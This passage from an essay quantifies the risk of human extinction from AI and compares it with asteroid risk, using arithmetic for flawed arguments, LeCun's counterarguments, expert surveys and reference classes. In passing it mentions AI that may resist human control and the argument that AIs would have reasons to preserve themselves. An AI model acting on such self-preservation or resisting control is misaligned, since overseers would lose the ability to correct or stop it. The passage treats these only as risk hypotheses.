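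Imagine someone who is 99% sure that the argument for zero risk is right. If it's wrong, they think AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next hundred years. Their overall probability is

0 × 99% + 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

This is 100 times Ord's estimate for an asteroid over the same period. The table gives the same comparison for other levels of confidence.

| Confidence that the risk is zero | Risk otherwise 0.1% | Risk otherwise 1% | Risk otherwise 10% |
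|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 times asteroid | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 99.99% | a tenth | equal | 10 times |
| 99.9999% | a thousandth | a hundredth | a tenth |

In the middle column, ranking AI below an asteroid requires more than 99.99% confidence. These aren't LeCun's numbers, and he could avoid the conclusion, but he would need a separate reason to think the risk would be tiny even if his main argument failed.

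Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, an article for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports the reasons Yann LeCun gave journalists in Seoul for calling AI domination of humanity science fiction. He said that current AI isn't clever enough to control people, and that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear. He also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

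Several arguments can justify more confidence than one, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. If each of LeCun's three arguments had a 10% chance of failing, and they failed independently, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three fail. If the risk in that case were 1%, the total would be 1 in 100,000, still ten times the asteroid risk. But the arguments aren't independent, because safety standards are much more likely to arrive in time if progress is gradual. A sudden jump could defeat both the argument about safety standards and the one about gradual progress. The first argument is about current AI, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the century.

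Disagreement among experts is another reason for doubt. Someone in LeCun's position has to be almost certain that Hinton's 10% to 20% is a mistake. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a tool that people can switch off and the other as an agent that may resist control. The less worried experts tended to know less about the arguments for danger, and 63% of the whole sample knew at most the name of a basic one, that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves. The less worried experts could still be right, but it's hard to be 99.99% confident that an argument fails without knowing what it is.

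### Does this inflate every danger?

One objection is that we could use the same arithmetic to make any story look alarming. We could list 10,000 strange ways for humanity to die out this century, such as an alien invasion or an ancient curse. If we are 99% sure that each is impossible, and give each a 1% chance if we're wrong, then each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Assuming they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them kills us all, which is absurd.

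The problem comes from giving every story the same 99% and the same 1%, not from the formula. If our argument against a curse were flawed, we still wouldn't have any reason to expect extinction by curse, so the second number should be minuscule. For AI, 1% lies between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to distrust those forecasts, but companies are trying to build the technology, and many people who understand it are worried. Price answers a similar objection in the same way, pointing out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

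Ord and colleagues also stress that allowing for mistakes can lower an estimate. It raises very low estimates only because a probability such as one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. Field mentions that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. If we thought his argument was 90% likely to be sound, and that the risk was 5% if it was unsound, our estimate would be about 90%, and it would be lower still if we doubted the argument more.

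A long record of similar cases can justify extreme confidence, though it takes about 3 million safe trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per trial is below one in a million. Physicists have a record that long for some particle collisions because cosmic rays cause them naturally. Billions of harmless conversations with chatbots aren't a comparable record, because people are worried about more capable systems that don't exist yet.

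A proof that disaster was impossible would also justify a very low estimate, if other people could check it and it covered the systems that companies might build. So would several independent lines of evidence. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. For AI, one argument might be that machines can't become capable enough to overpower us, and the other that people could reliably control them if they did. Neither is currently close to 99.9% likely to be right. LeCun himself accepts that AI already does more than repeat human knowledge in mathematics and software.

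### Which past cases are most like AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject reference classes for AI because none fits. In 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried a range of them anyway to see what they would imply. His *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* gives estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The table compares his averages over 50 years with Ord's estimate for an asteroid, about 1 in 2 million over the same period.

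| Past cases | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Compared with asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | 7 to 110 times |
| Incidents involving current AI | 0.072% | 0.14% | 1,400 to 2,800 times |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.065% | 1,300 to 46,000 times |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 56,000 to 79,000 times |
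| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 10,000 to 130,000 times |

All of these averages are above the asteroid estimate, by factors ranging from 7 to 130,000. The first row is partly circular because asteroids are among the "other proposed causes", so using it assumes that AI is roughly as dangerous as an asteroid. The product defects have the opposite problem, since a maker can recall a faulty car and most faulty cars don't kill anyone.

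Even within one reference class, the estimated risk depends on which species we count as intelligent. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only example of a newly intelligent species, that suggests a 50% risk. If we count all eight species of great ape, the estimate falls to 6.25%, because as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven haven't caused any extinctions. If we count all of the roughly 450 primates, it falls to 0.11%.

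The figure for earlier inventions depends on another choice. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that starts as if half an invention had caused extinction and another half had not. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

With 7 inventions on the list, the estimate is 6.25%, and with 80 it's about 0.6%. A short list gives a high estimate simply because it contains little evidence of safety. Somebody also has to decide which inventions seemed threatening enough to include.

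Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with a different set of cases. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person relies on. Someone who gives AI a 5% risk is probably thinking of humans and other animals, or of earlier inventions, and we can then discuss whether AI resembles either. This is a fair defence of using reference classes to examine opinions, but it doesn't make those opinions measurements, and Freitas-Groff himself calls the work rough and full of subjective choices.

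### Reporting two uncertain risks

A comparison can consist of two single numbers, two ranges, or the probability that one risk is higher than the other. The choice can give readers very different impressions of the same beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by asteroid in the next hundred years between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, and the risk from AI between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10. They consider every order of magnitude within each range equally likely.

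The two medians are one in a million for the asteroid and 1 in 10,000 for AI, so AI looks 100 times as dangerous. If the forecaster reports only the ranges, it looks as if nobody can say which risk is higher, because the asteroid's whole range lies inside AI's. But we can work out how likely each ranking is. AI's range covers six orders of magnitude, and the top four are all above the highest value for the asteroid. AI is therefore certain to be the higher risk in four cases out of six. In the other two, both risks lie in the same range and each is equally likely to be higher. If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that AI is the higher risk is

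4/6 + (2/6 × 1/2) = 5/6, or 83%

The average risk is 0.72% for AI and about 1 in 465,000 for the asteroid, a ratio of about 3,400. The highest values dominate the average, as they do with the XPT's answers.

The next table shows what happens if we move either end of AI's range and leave the asteroid's alone.

| Range for AI | Median | Average | Chance that AI is the higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
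| 1 in 10 million to 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.72% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 million to 1% | 1 in 32,000 | 0.087% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 billion to 10% | 1 in a million | 0.43% | 50% |

Lowering the top of the range from 10% to 1% cuts the average to about an eighth of its value but hardly affects whether AI ranks above an asteroid. Lowering the bottom to 1 in 100 billion, the smallest nonzero answer in the XPT, makes either one about equally likely to rank higher but cuts the average by less than half. People who disagree about which is more dangerous may therefore be disagreeing about the bottom of the range, which matters little for most decisions.

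For a single decision by someone who accepts these ranges, the average is the right probability to use. It weights each possible value of the risk by the chance that the value is correct, following the same reasoning as the formula for flawed arguments. The probability that AI is the higher risk can't replace the average, because it doesn't measure how much higher the risk is.

Before relying on the average, though, a government can check how high the risk must be to justify a policy. Suppose it is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, and counts only the eight billion people alive today. A $1 billion research programme that reduces the risk from AI by a hundredth of its value would be worthwhile if that risk is above 1 in 800,000. The forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that it is. The government can approve the programme without settling whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%, since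 both are far above the threshold.

A ban that costs $10 trillion and halves the risk is a harder case, because it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 in 4,000. The median of 1 in 10,000 is below that threshold, but the average of 0.72% is far above it. If the top of the range were 0.1% instead of 10%, the average would drop to about 1 in 9,200 and the ban would no longer be worthwhile, although AI would still have a 75% chance of being more dangerous than an asteroid. The decision therefore depends on how seriously to take the highest estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify. In this case the government should look at the whole range and try to find out more, unless waiting would itself be dangerous.

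Readers of the comparison also need to know how good the evidence is. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports the likelihood of an outcome separately from its confidence in the finding. The forecaster could this way report, with low confidence, an average risk of 0.72% for AI and, with much higher confidence, a risk of 1 in 465,000 for an asteroid.
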